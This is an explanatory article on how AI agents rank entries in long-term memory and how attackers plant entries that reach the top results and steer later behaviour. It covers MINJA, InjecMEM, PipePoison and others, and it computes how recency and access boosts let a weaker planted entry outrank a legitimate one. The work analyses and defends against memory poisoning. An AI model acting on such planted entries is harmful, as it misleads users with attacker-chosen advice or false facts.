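# Manipulation of Retrieval Ranking in AI Agents' Long-Term Memory

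## How does an agent choose what to recall from long-term memory?

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. The model retains nothing between sessions and can use only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. Long-term memory is a database outside the model. Each *memory entry* in it holds a fact, a past exchange or a lesson that the agent can recall in a later session. The database soon holds far more than fits in the context window, so a search step ranks the entries for each query and passes only the top few to the model. Anything that changes this ranking changes what information the agent has when it acts, even if the stored entries stay the same. The ranking can change through ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks.

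### From writing to the context window

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of an entry into six phases, of which four matter for ranking. In the write phase the agent commits text to memory, perhaps because the user told it to, perhaps as a summary of a conversation or a note on something it met on a web page. In the store phase the software indexes the text, merges it with other entries and lets its weight decay. Retrieval brings some entries back into the context window, and in the execute phase they influence the model's plans and its use of tools. (The remaining phases cover sharing between agents, and deletion or rollback.)

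The index usually rests on *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, an early memory design for chatbots, encode every conversation turn and every summary in advance. When the user writes something, they encode the current conversation with the same model and look for the stored vectors nearest to it. The common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

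cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An entry's *relevance* to the query is this similarity or a score computed from it.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a developer's query, "How do we release the billing service?", has the vector (1, 0), and the store holds three entries:

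- A, "Run the database migration before releasing the billing service": (0.8, 0.6), similarity 0.80
- B, "The billing service now runs on the new cluster": (0.7, 0.7), similarity 0.71
- C, "The billing team meets on Tuesdays": (0.6, 0.8), similarity 0.60

The search returns the *top-k*, the k highest-ranked entries. With k = 2, the model receives A and B but not C, and it makes no difference whether C ranked third or three-thousandth.

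Working systems add steps around this core. *MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes a memory for personal assistants that runs a vector search and a keyword search in parallel, merges the results, and re-ranks them by four factors. If the matches are too weak, it returns nothing. Otherwise, it removes duplicates and returns the top-k entries. It then records in the database which entries it returned and when, so later rankings depend on earlier results.

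### Where the idea of counting use came from

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters, each run by a language model, into a simulated town and had every character keep a log of all it perceived. The log quickly outgrew the context window, so they scored each entry as a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

In their implementation, all three weights are 1. Relevance is cosine similarity. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the agent writes the entry. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last *retrieved* the entry. Its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, is about 138 game hours, or a little under six days.

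Park and colleagues rescale each of the three terms so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then add them. The worst match in the store can therefore outrank the best. It scores 2 if it is the most recently used and most important entry, while the best match scores only 1 if it is the least recently used and least important. They wanted recency to keep this morning's events within a character's attention, which it does, but because recency is measured from the last retrieval, recalling an entry also makes it more likely to be recalled again. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

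MemoryBank took its rule from psychology. Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the nineteenth century that people lose newly learned material quickly at first and then more slowly, and that review flattens the curve. Zhong and colleagues write this as

R = e^(−t/S)

where R is retention, t is the time elapsed and S is the strength of the memory. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0. If t counts days, an entry that nobody recalls is down to 0.37 after one day, while an entry with four recalls behind it stands at 0.82 a day after the last of them. The half-life works out at 0.69 · S, so every recall lengthens it by the same amount, with no ceiling.

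Zhong and colleagues use R to decide what to forget and vector similarity to search. They call their model of forgetting "exploratory and highly simplified", which is fair. People practise a fact each time they recall it, but a database row doesn't decay with time, so the designer has to impose the decay and decide what counts as practice.

Later designs mostly keep the curve but change how strength grows. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), strength rises with the logarithm of the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, together with terms for importance, confirmation and emotional salience. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) borrows instead from ACT-R, a computational theory of human cognition. Its base term is log(n + 1) − d · log(Δt + 1) plus a weight for salience, where n is the number of successful uses,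 Δt is the time since a qualifying event and d is a decay rate.

### What designers hope to gain

*Agent Memory Staleness*, from Mem0, a company that sells a memory layer for agents, criticizes similarity scores for ignoring time. A store may hold an old and a current breakfast preference for the same user in almost the same words. In Mem0's own small test, the outdated preference scored 0.3144 and the current one 0.3136. Two entries about a support ticket, one from this week and one from last quarter, differed by 0.0001. When scores are this close, the order they give is effectively arbitrary, and a second signal has to settle it.

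Mem0 prefers use to calendar age as that signal, arguing that an entry that keeps getting selected has proved useful in operation. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the search itself selected the entry. Sun concedes that MemX tracks which entries a search returned, but not whether the agent used them or whether they improved the outcome.

There is little published evidence of a benefit. According to Mem0's summary, its feature moved the correct entry to first place in three of four cases, but the results table shows that one of those three was already first. The proper comparison is three correct first places with the feature on against two with it off, in a store of eight entries. MemX ranks a correct entry first for 91.3% of answerable queries in its default benchmark, but the benchmark creates every entry with its counters at zero, so the result doesn't show whether counting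 helps.

*CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) uses a purpose-built benchmark with 76 entries on eight topics and 100 rounds of queries, in which some topics come up far more often than others. Each entry has a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks by 1% each round and rises by 0.2 whenever the entry matches the query well enough. At the end, entries used at least once had a mean weight of 0.644, compared with 0.605 for entries never used. This gap of 0.039 was the best result of the five methods compared, though it comes from runs with a single random seed. Two of the methods ended with the unused entries weighing more than the used ones.

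### Formulas in current systems

A *usage boost* is the factor or term by which an entry's access count or last use raises its score. Mem0 released its version, Memory Decay, on 4 May 2026, as Mem0 records in its changelog. It is off by default. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, the search multiplies each candidate's relevance by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5:

| State of the entry | Factor |
|---|---|
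| Just accessed, or just added | about 1.5 |
| Touched today | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Idle for a few days | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Idle for weeks | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Idle for many months or years | about 0.3 |

The search collects three times as many candidates as the caller requests (k), with a minimum of 50. It calculates each candidate's score by multiplication, sorts the candidates by score and returns the top k. It also records the retrieval as one "touch" in each returned entry's history, which keeps only the last 20 touches.

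The factor can change the order of the three entries about the billing service. If the agent has not needed entry A for some weeks (factor 0.5), accessed B earlier today (1.3) and retrieved C a moment ago for another question (1.5), the scores become 0.40 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.90 for C. The model now receives the entries about the new cluster and the Tuesday meeting, but not the instruction to run the migration first.

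According to Mem0's launch post, the factor varies fivefold between fresh and stale entries, so a stale entry needs more than five times the relevance of a fresh one to rank above it. Mem0 nevertheless describes the band as too narrow ever to dominate relevance. In the company's own test, the entries that matched their queries all scored between 0.29 and 0.34, close enough for the factor to decide their order.

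OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a hybrid-memory plugin with a milder count and a stronger clock. Its documentation, *Dynamic Salience Scoring*, gives two multipliers:

boost = 1 + 0.1 · ln(n + 1)

decay = 1 / (1 + d/30)

Here n is the number of recalls and d is the number of days since the last one. A hundred recalls yield a boost of 1.46. The decay factor is 0.5 after 30 days without access, 0.33 after 60 and 0.25 after 90. The documentation gives a half-life of 30 days, but this is right only for the first halving; the second takes another 60 days. An entry with 100 recalls, the last of them today, scores 2.9 times as high as an equally relevant one that has not been accessed for a month. Recency contributes more to that ratio (a factor of 2.0) than the hundred recalls do (a factor of 1.46). The plugin applies this scoring to every search and lookup, with no option to turn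 it off.

The most elaborate of these formulas is in conch-core, a memory library written in Rust. The source file, conch_core's *recall.rs*, computes

score = fused rank × strength × recency × access weight

Fused rank combines a keyword search and a vector search by *reciprocal rank fusion*: an entry in position p on a list earns 1/(60 + p), and the library adds up what it earns on the two lists. Strength decays with the time since last access, at 2% a day for facts and 6% for episodes, more slowly if the entry is important, and each recall adds 0.10 or 0.20 back, up to a maximum of 1. Recency runs from the creation of the entry. It falls to half after seven days and stops at a floor of 0.3, which an entry reaches after about 20 days. The access weight is

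1 + log(n + 1) / log(n_max + 1)

where n_max is the highest access count in the store. It runs from 1 for an entry that nobody has recalled to 2 for the most recalled one.

The access weight's factor of 2 can by itself lift the fiftieth-best match above the best one. An entry ranked first on both lists gets a fused score of 2/61, or 0.033. An entry ranked fiftieth on both gets 2/110, or 0.018, so the best match scores only 1.8 times as high. Fusion keeps each entry's position but discards how well it matched, which gives the other factors a large influence on the final ranking.

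### How fast the boost grows

Most designers use a logarithm so that a few popular entries do not dominate the ranking. The table compares several published rules with a linear boost of 0.1 per access, included only as a reference point.

| Rule | 1 access | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear yardstick, 1 + 0.1n | 1.10 | 2.00 | 11.0 | 101 |
| mnemex, n^0.6 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 15.8 | 63.1 |
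| OpenMemory, 1 + 0.3 ln(n + 1) | 1.21 | 1.72 | 2.38 | 3.07 |
| OpenClaw plugin, 1 + 0.1 ln(n + 1) | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| conch-core, if the highest count is 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

The second rule comes from Glama's *Temporal Decay Scoring Algorithm*, a hosted copy of the documentation for the memory server mnemex, which says the exponent is below 1 to avoid over-rewarding high counts. Even so, the rule's boost is twice the linear rule's at 10 accesses, and it is 63 at 1,000. OpenMemory's *Decay Algorithm* uses the same form of formula as the OpenClaw plugin but with a multiplier three times as large, so ten accesses make an entry 72% stronger than it would be with none.

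Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in recalls adds roughly the same amount, about 0.23 for the plugin. The first ten recalls therefore add about as much as the next ninety, or the nine hundred after that. This slows the rise of entries that are already recalled often, but does very little to slow entries with few recalls. In conch-core, the weight also depends on how often other entries have been recalled. An entry with ten recalls gets the full 2.0 if no other entry has more, but 1.35 once another entry has reached a thousand.

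### Which clock, and whether to add or multiply

Two clocks hide behind the word "recency". One starts when the agent writes the entry, and no search can turn it back. The other starts again at every access. The retriever in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has only the second. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* gives its score as

similarity + (1 − decay rate)^(hours since last access)

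and LangChain notes in its current documentation that frequently accessed objects therefore stay "fresh" and score higher.

In *Recency Boost*, from the database company Redis, the default score is 0.8 times similarity plus 0.2 times recency. Recency scores time since creation and time since last access separately, giving the first a 60% weight and a half-life of 30 days, and the second a 40% weight and a half-life of 7 days. For a 60-day-old entry, recency adds 0.10 to the score if the agent recalled the entry yesterday, and 0.03 if the agent has never recalled it. In LangChain's formula, with a decay rate of 0.01 per hour, recency adds 0.79 in the first case and practically zero in the second.

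Parameter names can also be misleading. *Multi-Dimensional Retrieval*, the documentation of the memory database MeridianDB, gives the weight as e^(−t/h) and calls h a half-life, but after time h the weight has fallen to 37% rather than 50%. With h set to seven days, the weight halves in just under five days.

Which entries can benefit from the boost depends on whether a system adds it to the score or multiplies the score by it. An added boost is the same size for every entry, relevant or not, and its weight limits its effect. Under Redis' defaults, the last-access clock can contribute at most 0.08. Similarity has a weight of 0.8, so a recent recall can make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.10. LangChain's added term can reach 1, which is as much as a perfect match contributes.

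When a boost multiplies relevance, an entry with no relevance still scores zero. Among entries that match to some degree, a well-used entry outranks a better match once the ratio of their boosts exceeds the ratio of their similarities. In the billing example, A and C have similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, so C outranks A once its boost is more than 1.33 times A's. Lai, whose system ranks entries by weight times similarity, describes this effect as intended, so that a perfect match with a weight near zero ranks below a moderate match that has been heavily reinforced.

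### Three sources of skew

A *planted entry* is one whose content an attacker has got into the memory store. Its accesses are counted in the same way as any other entry's. Lin and colleagues warn that retaining entries by how often or how recently they were accessed may preserve adversarial ones while legitimate ones drop out.

The counting rule can also skew rankings without an attack. Mem0's eight-entry test included a fact about a user's penicillin allergy and a trivia article on the discovery of penicillin. With Memory Decay off, the allergy ranked first for a query about it, with a score of 0.3179. The tester then ran 12 rounds of warm-up queries that built up the trivia article's access history. With Memory Decay on, the article ranked first with a score of 0.3920, and the allergy was no longer in the top five. Mem0 itself advises against using the feature for stores dominated by facts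 that stay true until someone revokes them, such as allergies, legal commitments or security credentials.

Which events a system counts matters just as much. Sun compares two hypothetical entries of equal relevance and importance. An administrator has opened the first 50 times, most recently yesterday, but searches have returned it only twice, the last time 15 days ago. Searches have returned the second 25 times, most recently yesterday, but people have opened it only three times, the last time a month ago. The second entry scores higher, 0.656 to 0.577, if the system counts appearances in search results, but the first scores higher, 0.659 to 0.527, if it counts openings. Nearly all of the reversal comes from the recency term, because MemX gives recency a weight of 0.25 and the count only 0.05.

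Many agents also search their memory without a request from anyone, on a schedule or while monitoring something. Such a search is called a *self-triggered query*. The OpenClaw plugin increments its counters for every entry that automatic recall places in the context, just as it does for a deliberate lookup. Redis updates an entry's last-access time whenever the entry appears in search results, but at most once an hour, to reduce load on the database. An agent that runs the same check every hour would stay within this limit and still keep the entries it finds permanently fresh, with no user involved.

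## How do planted entries get into memory and into the top results?

A planted entry does harm only if it gets into the store, reaches the top-k for some later query, and then changes what the agent does. Researchers use inconsistent names for success at these stages, and a published "attack success rate" may refer to the first stage or the last. Here, the *retrieval success rate* is the share of target queries for which a planted entry reaches the top-k, and the *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

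### What the attacker can reach

Researchers make different assumptions about how much access the attacker has. Chen and colleagues (2024) assume in their AgentPoison attack that the attacker can insert entries directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, object that many deployments may not offer this access. An intruder with such access could probably also edit or delete legitimate entries, which would be a bigger problem than manipulated ranking.

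Dong and colleagues dropped that assumption in MINJA (2025). Their attacker only sends ordinary queries, and the agent writes the resulting exchanges to memory. The attack works only if the victim's agent later reads from the same store, for example because several users share one memory. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *InjecMEM* that MINJA also needs a fairly complex series of interactions and works only on later queries that contain a particular term. Their attack, also called InjecMEM, needs a single exchange and can target a whole topic, such as health. It requires no access to the memory system's internals but full access to the language model's. An attacker has this access if the agent runs on a published open-weight model, but not if the model is available only through a company's interface.

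The least demanding attacks rely on content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a code repository or a product review. Zang and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official download source for a software package. The agent saves this as an installation note and, in a later session, recommends the server when someone asks it to deploy the package. The attacker never contacts the agent and doesn't know what is in its memory or exactly what it will be asked. An agent that also browses on its own schedule can pick up such a page with no user present.

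Even here, the agent has to come across the page. Zang and colleagues assume that it does when they test PipePoison, the attack they built for this setting. In their standard test, a tool gives the agent three results, including the planted text, so the success rates apply only to agents that have already read it.

### How text becomes a memory entry

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory:

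- Something in the input tells the agent to save a piece of information, and the agent saves it as given.
- The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The context window fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into a summary that goes into memory.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

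Only the first channel requires text that looks like a command. False information gets in through the other three if the model classes it as worth keeping, which makes it hard to filter. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection, the insertion of hostile instructions into text that a model reads. The best one caught 84% of the planted texts that carried recognizable signs of an attack, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

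The MPBench benchmark contains 3,240 attack cases for two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The average attack success rate was 50.46% and the average retrieval success rate was 41.05%, but both terms have different meanings here than above. "Attack success" is the share of cases in which the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. "Retrieval success" is how often the agent's answer in a later session reflected the instruction, counting only the cases where the agent had stored it, so it combines retrieval with use. MPBench does not measure rank.

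The two agents also differ widely, which the averages obscure. HERMES stored the planted instruction in 66.7% of cases and later followed it in 64.7% of those. OpenClaw stored it in 34.3% of cases and followed it in 17.4% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products gives an end-to-end success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

Dash and colleagues attribute the storage gap to HERMES's looser policy on what to save. Much of the remaining gap comes from retrieval. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a stored entry reaches the model without being ranked against other entries. By default, OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls the search tool. The OpenClaw plugin discussed earlier recalls entries automatically, so it would presumably weaken this protection.

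How the software stores a text also affects how often attacks succeed. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten undefended language models on 1,227 hand-checked cases, and 62.55% of the responses matched the attacker's target. The rate was 67.9% when the memory kept each text whole, 63.1% when it kept texts alongside summaries of them, and 56.6% when it split them into single facts. Splitting can separate a false claim from the words that would have matched the later query. The source of the text made less difference. Entries from tools and from other agents succeeded in about 64% of trials, and entries from the user in 61%. Gao and colleagues conclude that external channels are the more critical attack surface, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

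Checking each new entry against trusted ones works well if the entry is obviously harmful. In the same benchmark, this check cut the success rate of such entries from 45% to 5%. Planted entries that sound harmless and take effect only in a particular later situation still succeeded 28% of the time, down from 77% without the check.

### How PipePoison scores each stage

Making a planted text easier to retrieve can make it less likely to survive storage. Zang and colleagues showed this with four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Adding retrieval cues to the text lowered the share of cases in which the attacker's message survived storage from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory software then rewrote the text as it saved it, which cut the retrieval success rate from 93.1% to 77.9%. Summarizing, which designers introduced to save space, therefore also gives some protection.

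PipePoison works around this by running each draft of the text through the attacker's own copies of agent systems and scoring the stages separately. The writing score looks at every entry that the draft caused the memory to add or change, and takes the highest value of

W = √(s · c)

where s is the entry's similarity to the attacker's goal and c is the share of key terms, from the goal and the target topic, that survived the rewriting. Both run from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, an entry can't make up for one with the other: with s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, W is only 0.30.

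The retrieval score R is 1 if that best entry appears in the top-k for a representative query and 0 if it does not. For the use score, the agent answers the same query twice, once with the entry in its context and once without:

U = a / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the attacker's goal when the entry is present, and b is the same similarity when the entry is absent. If the entry has no effect, a equals b and U is 0.5. PipePoison keeps a separate writing instruction for each of the three stages. After a failed draft, it revises only the instruction for the stage that is limiting the attack, then generates a completely new draft from all three instructions.

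Zang and colleagues used these scores only to guide the revision. They measured results with yes-or-no tests on separate victim systems, which gave the attack no feedback. They combined three agent frameworks with four memory systems, including Mem0's, and filled each store with 1,000 legitimate entries, some of which held the correct answers. With k = 5, the attacker's message survived storage in 76.1% of trials, a planted entry reached the top five in 94.2%, and the agent acted on it in 73.4%. Without planted text, the agents met the attacker's goal in 0.35% of trials. The attack still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time when the attacker's copies included neither the victim's software nor its models.

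They also re-ran MINJA, delivering its text through outside content instead of queries. This adapted version scored 58.3% for storage, 87.6% for retrieval and 48.2% for attack success. Dong and colleagues designed MINJA to work through queries, so these figures don't measure how well it performs in its original setting.

Retrieval succeeds more often than storage because Zang and colleagues count any entry derived from the planted text as retrieved, even if it has lost the attacker's message. In at least 18% of PipePoison trials, the entry that reached the top five no longer carried the message. The agent acted on about 96% of the entries that still carried it. Most failed attempts therefore failed at storage, and the 94.2% retrieval rate overstates how often the model saw the attacker's message.

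### Competing for a place in the top-k

To reach the model, a planted entry only has to match the query better than the k-th best legitimate entry. In the billing example, entries A, B and C have similarities of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.60 to the query, and k is 2. A planted entry with a similarity of 0.75 pushes B out and reaches the model alongside A. Two more legitimate entries at 0.78 and 0.77 would keep it out, but a thousand unrelated entries about office holidays would not. If k were 5 and the store held only these three legitimate entries on the subject, the planted entry would get in even if it matched the query poorly. An entry that just misses on relevance may still get in later if the system adds a usage boost.

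When Zang and colleagues enlarged the store from 100 legitimate entries to 3,000, with k fixed at 5, the retrieval success rate fell in all four test settings, with the largest drop from 99% to 77%. Attack success was still between 59% and 69% with 3,000 entries, so adding legitimate entries is a weak defence.

Reducing k had a larger effect. Attack success was 34% to 39% at k = 1, compared with 67% to 73% at k = 5, and raising k further added little. The lower rate is still worrying because it means the planted entry ranked first in at least a third of trials, even though the stores contained the correct answer. Setting k to 1 also deprives the agent of most of the legitimate context it would otherwise have.

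The topic of entries added after an attack matters more than their number. Zang and colleagues tested a retriever that gives older entries less weight and ran 100 more sessions after the attack. Attack success fell to 57–66% when the new entries were unrelated to the target topic and to 49–59% when they were related. Detecting and consolidating contradictory entries had the largest effect of the eight defences they tried, cutting retrieval success to 56–69% and attack success to 41–48%.

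Planted text also competes with other tool results before it is stored. When the planted text was the only result a tool returned, the attacker's message reached memory in 75% to 83% of trials. With ten results, it reached memory in 52% to 61%, because the memory system had more material to condense and was less likely to keep any one item.

InjecMEM shows that a planted entry is retrieved less often as the store fills up. Tian and colleagues planted one entry per topic and then kept feeding the agent ordinary conversations. On average, the entry came up for 61.4% of first queries on its topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. A plain paragraph on the topic started almost as high, at 58.1%, but averaged only 8.8% over fifty queries. InjecMEM's entry covers a topic more broadly, so it matches more of the questions that people might ask. The paper's headline retrieval success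 rate of 46.5% is the mean of the three averages, so it depends on the time spans chosen.

An attacker can also split a message across several entries that each look harmless, but all of them must then reach the top-k together. Gao and colleagues included such cases in their benchmark, with k = 3. When they added defences that applied as entries were written to memory, 38.6% of the split messages got past them but were never retrieved in full. When all the pieces were retrieved together, they influenced the answer in 83.6% of cases. Split messages succeeded much more often as k increased from 2, which is another reason to keep k small.

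Weighting relevance by how far the operator trusts each source cut the success of split messages from 52% to 17%, because losing one piece breaks the message. It barely changed the success of single harmful entries, which fell from 45% to 44%. But in these main tests, each store held only the background notes for its own case and the planted text, and the ranking depended on shared words rather than embeddings. A single planted entry competed with few others, so its success is weak evidence of how it would do in a store with thousands of entries.

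### When a retrieved entry has no effect

Even when an entry reaches the top-k, the model may not follow its instruction. Tian and colleagues paired the same topical cues with instructions phrased in different ways. The agent retrieved a version written with GCG, an established technique for optimizing hostile text, about as often as InjecMEM's own version (61.1% and 61.4% of first queries). When retrieved, InjecMEM's version produced the attacker's output 76.6% of the time, while the GCG version never did. Success also depended closely on the model. A command tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 worked in 78.4% of retrievals on that model but in none on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, although tuning on two sizes at once recovered part of the loss.

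A 2026 course project by Stanford students found the widest gap between how often planted entries ranked highly and how often they changed the assistant's answer. The students trained a small language model to write planted entries for a simulated finance assistant, such as a false figure for the user's rent. The planted entry reached the top five results in 96.5% of 600 episodes, but the assistant gave the false value in only 53 episodes (8.8%). That rate was 6.8% when the assistant could also see part of the user's transaction ledger and 10.7% when it had no ledger data.

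In a separate test with hand-written entries, the students compared an assistant that could choose whether to consult its tools with one that had to consult them. The first adopted the planted value in 5 of 18 answers (27.8%) and the second in 1 of 18 (5.6%). These samples are too small to estimate a rate, but the result agrees with the ledger comparison that an agent is harder to mislead when it can check a memory against an authoritative record.

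The next table puts the results on a common footing, with the last column as a share of all trials.

| Test | Attacker's message stored | Planted entry in top-k | Agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipePoison, 12 set-ups | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |
| MINJA, adapted to outside content | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| InjecMEM on MemoryOS | logged automatically | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| InjecMEM on MemGPT | logged automatically | 37.2% | 18.1% |
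| MPBench, HERMES | 66.7% | no ranking | about 43% |
| MPBench, OpenClaw | 34.3% | not measured | about 5% |
| Stanford student project | written directly | 96.5% | 8.8% |

In PipePoison, most failed attempts fail because the planted entry is never stored. In InjecMEM on MemoryOS, most fail at retrieval, and in the student project, most fail because the assistant does not use the entry it retrieved. An operator who monitored only rank would therefore judge the student attack the most dangerous in the table, although it is one of the least effective. The ledger explains little of the difference in effectiveness between the student attack and PipePoison, since the assistant resisted almost as well without one. The difference more likely comes from the quality of the planted text. The students' 3-billion-parameter model picked from a fixed menu of options, while PipePoison had GPT-5.4 rewrite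 the whole text after each failure.

Retrieval is necessary for a planted entry to cause harm, though not sufficient. Gao and colleagues took cases in which the model had given the attacker's answer, removed the planted material from the retrieved entries and ran the same query again. Between 89% and 96% of the answers became correct again, depending on the type of attack. Keeping planted entries out of the top-k would therefore have prevented most of the harm, even if they had stayed in the store.

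### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All of these success rates come from test systems in which researchers played the attacker. Dash and colleagues mention "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, citing reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and by research teams at Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks. In their one sentence on these incidents, they do not distinguish criminal attacks from researchers' demonstrations on commercial products. In the trade press, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) introduces the technique as something researchers are warning about and refers to a recent alert from the security company Forcepoint.

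A demonstration on a commercial product would show that the weakness exists outside test systems, but not how often anyone exploits it or whether ranking played a part. The experiments don't show how often attacks occur either, because they start after the agent has encountered the planted text. To estimate risk from PipePoison's 73.4%, an operator would need to know how often agents read such pages in ordinary use, which none of these studies measures.

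## How can recency and access counts lift a planted entry above legitimate ones?

A planted entry that matches the query slightly worse than the legitimate entries can still outrank them if the system rewards use. Suppose the search multiplies each entry's relevance s by a usage boost b. A planted entry with relevance s_p and boost b_p outranks a legitimate one with relevance s_l and boost b_l when

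s_p · b_p > s_l · b_l

or, rearranged,

b_p / b_l > s_l / s_p

A planted entry needs a large enough boost to outweigh its lower relevance. If it is 10% less relevant than a legitimate entry, a boost just over 11% larger is enough. It has to outrank the k-th best legitimate entry, just as it would if ranking used relevance alone.

No published experiment appears to test an access-count boost alone as an attack, so the argument about counts rests on the ranking formulas. Researchers have tested some related factors, including repetition, copying and forged labels.

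### How much a bounded boost can reverse

If every boost lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the attacker does best when the planted entry's boost is U and the legitimate entry's is L. The planted entry's boost is then U/L times the legitimate entry's, so boosts cannot lift it above the legitimate entry if s_p/s_l is below L/U.

Mem0's Memory Decay uses factors from 0.3 to 1.5, so L/U is 0.2. A planted entry at the full 1.5 can therefore outrank a legitimate entry with nearly five times its relevance, if the legitimate entry has been idle for so long that its factor has fallen to 0.3. If the legitimate entry's relevance is 0.80, the planted entry's must be above 0.16. That threshold rises to 0.27 if the legitimate entry's factor has dropped only to 0.5 after some weeks, and to 0.69 if the agent used the entry earlier that day and its factor is 1.3.

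The guarantee of a fifth is weak because the factor can lift an entry above one up to 5 times as relevant, while in Mem0's own test the best matching entry was at most 1.17 times as relevant as the worst. Mem0's search also applies the factor only to candidates it has already selected by relevance, which excludes planted entries on unrelated subjects but probably not one that an attacker wrote to match the target topic.

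The OpenClaw plugin's decay factor has no floor and its access boost has no ceiling, so L/U is zero. If a legitimate entry goes unread for long enough, any entry with positive relevance can overtake it.

### Twenty accesses, or seven

A planted entry with relevance 0.70 can outrank a legitimate entry with relevance 0.80 that the agent has retrieved 3 times, if the agent has retrieved the planted one at least 20 times. This example assumes for now that the agent last used both at the same time, so recency favors neither. After n accesses, the plugin's rule gives an entry a boost of 1 + 0.1 ln(n + 1), so the legitimate entry's boost is 1.139 and its score is 0.911. To beat that score, the planted entry needs a boost above 0.911/0.70, or 1.301. That requires ln(n + 1) > 3.01, so n + 1 must exceed 20.3. The planted entry scores 0.910 at 19 accesses and 0.913 at 20.

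Under a linear rule, 1 + 0.05n, the legitimate entry scores 0.92. The planted entry reaches 0.91 with six accesses and 0.945 with seven. (A cap of 1.3 on the boost would stop it under either rule, though only just.)

The two rules look much less alike once the legitimate entry has a longer history. With the same relevances, the planted entry needs this many accesses to overtake:

| Accesses of the legitimate entry | Logarithmic rule | Linear rule |
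|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 |
| 10 | 64 | 15 |
| 30 | 211 | 38 |
| 100 | 814 | 118 |

Under the linear rule, a planted entry needs about 14% more accesses than the legitimate entry, plus three, to outrank it. Under the logarithmic rule, it needs several times as many accesses as the legitimate entry. The condition is n_p + 1 > 4.17 · (n_l + 1)^1.14, where n_p and n_l are the access counts of the planted and legitimate entries. The logarithmic rule protects entries that the agent uses often but does little for an entry that nobody has needed yet, such as an emergency contact, which a planted entry can outrank with four accesses.

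The logarithm also makes it harder for a poor match to outrank a legitimate entry. Against the same legitimate entry with 3 accesses, a planted entry with a relevance of 0.60 needs 177 accesses under the logarithmic rule, compared with 11 under the linear one. At a relevance of 0.50, it needs about 3,700 under the logarithmic rule and 17 under the linear one. A logarithmic count on its own is therefore dangerous mainly when the planted entry is almost as relevant as the legitimate one.

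Recency can lift the planted entry above the legitimate one faster than access counts can. The plugin's decay factor cuts an entry's score by a quarter within ten days of its last recall. Suppose the agent stored the planted entry today and has never recalled it, and last recalled the legitimate entry ten days ago. The legitimate entry now scores 0.683. If the system treats a newly stored entry as newly used, the planted one scores 0.70 and ranks higher, which is the same effect that twenty accesses would have.

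### How a planted entry collects its boost

Many systems give a new entry full recency before anyone has used it. In conch-core, a new entry that ranks 143rd in both the keyword and the vector search outranks one that ranks first in both but whose recency has fallen to the minimum of 0.3. This assumes that other factors are equal and that the search considers at least 143 candidates. MemoryOS, one of the memory systems in the InjecMEM tests, keeps the latest exchanges in a short queue and puts all of them into the prompt without ranking them, according to Tian and colleagues. A planted exchange therefore stays in the prompt until newer ones push it out.

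A planted entry's recency advantage fades with time. Zang and colleagues' time-weighted retriever worked against their planted entries once 100 later sessions had added newer material. A planted entry keeps its advantage only if it is read again or copied into a new entry.

If each access resets the time used to calculate recency, an occasional read is enough to keep an entry's recency score high. In LangChain's formula, again with a decay rate of 0.01 per hour, recency adds 0.18 to the score of an entry that the agent last read a week ago and 0.79 to the score of one it read yesterday. To rank higher, the entry read a week ago needs a similarity score about 0.60 above the other's.

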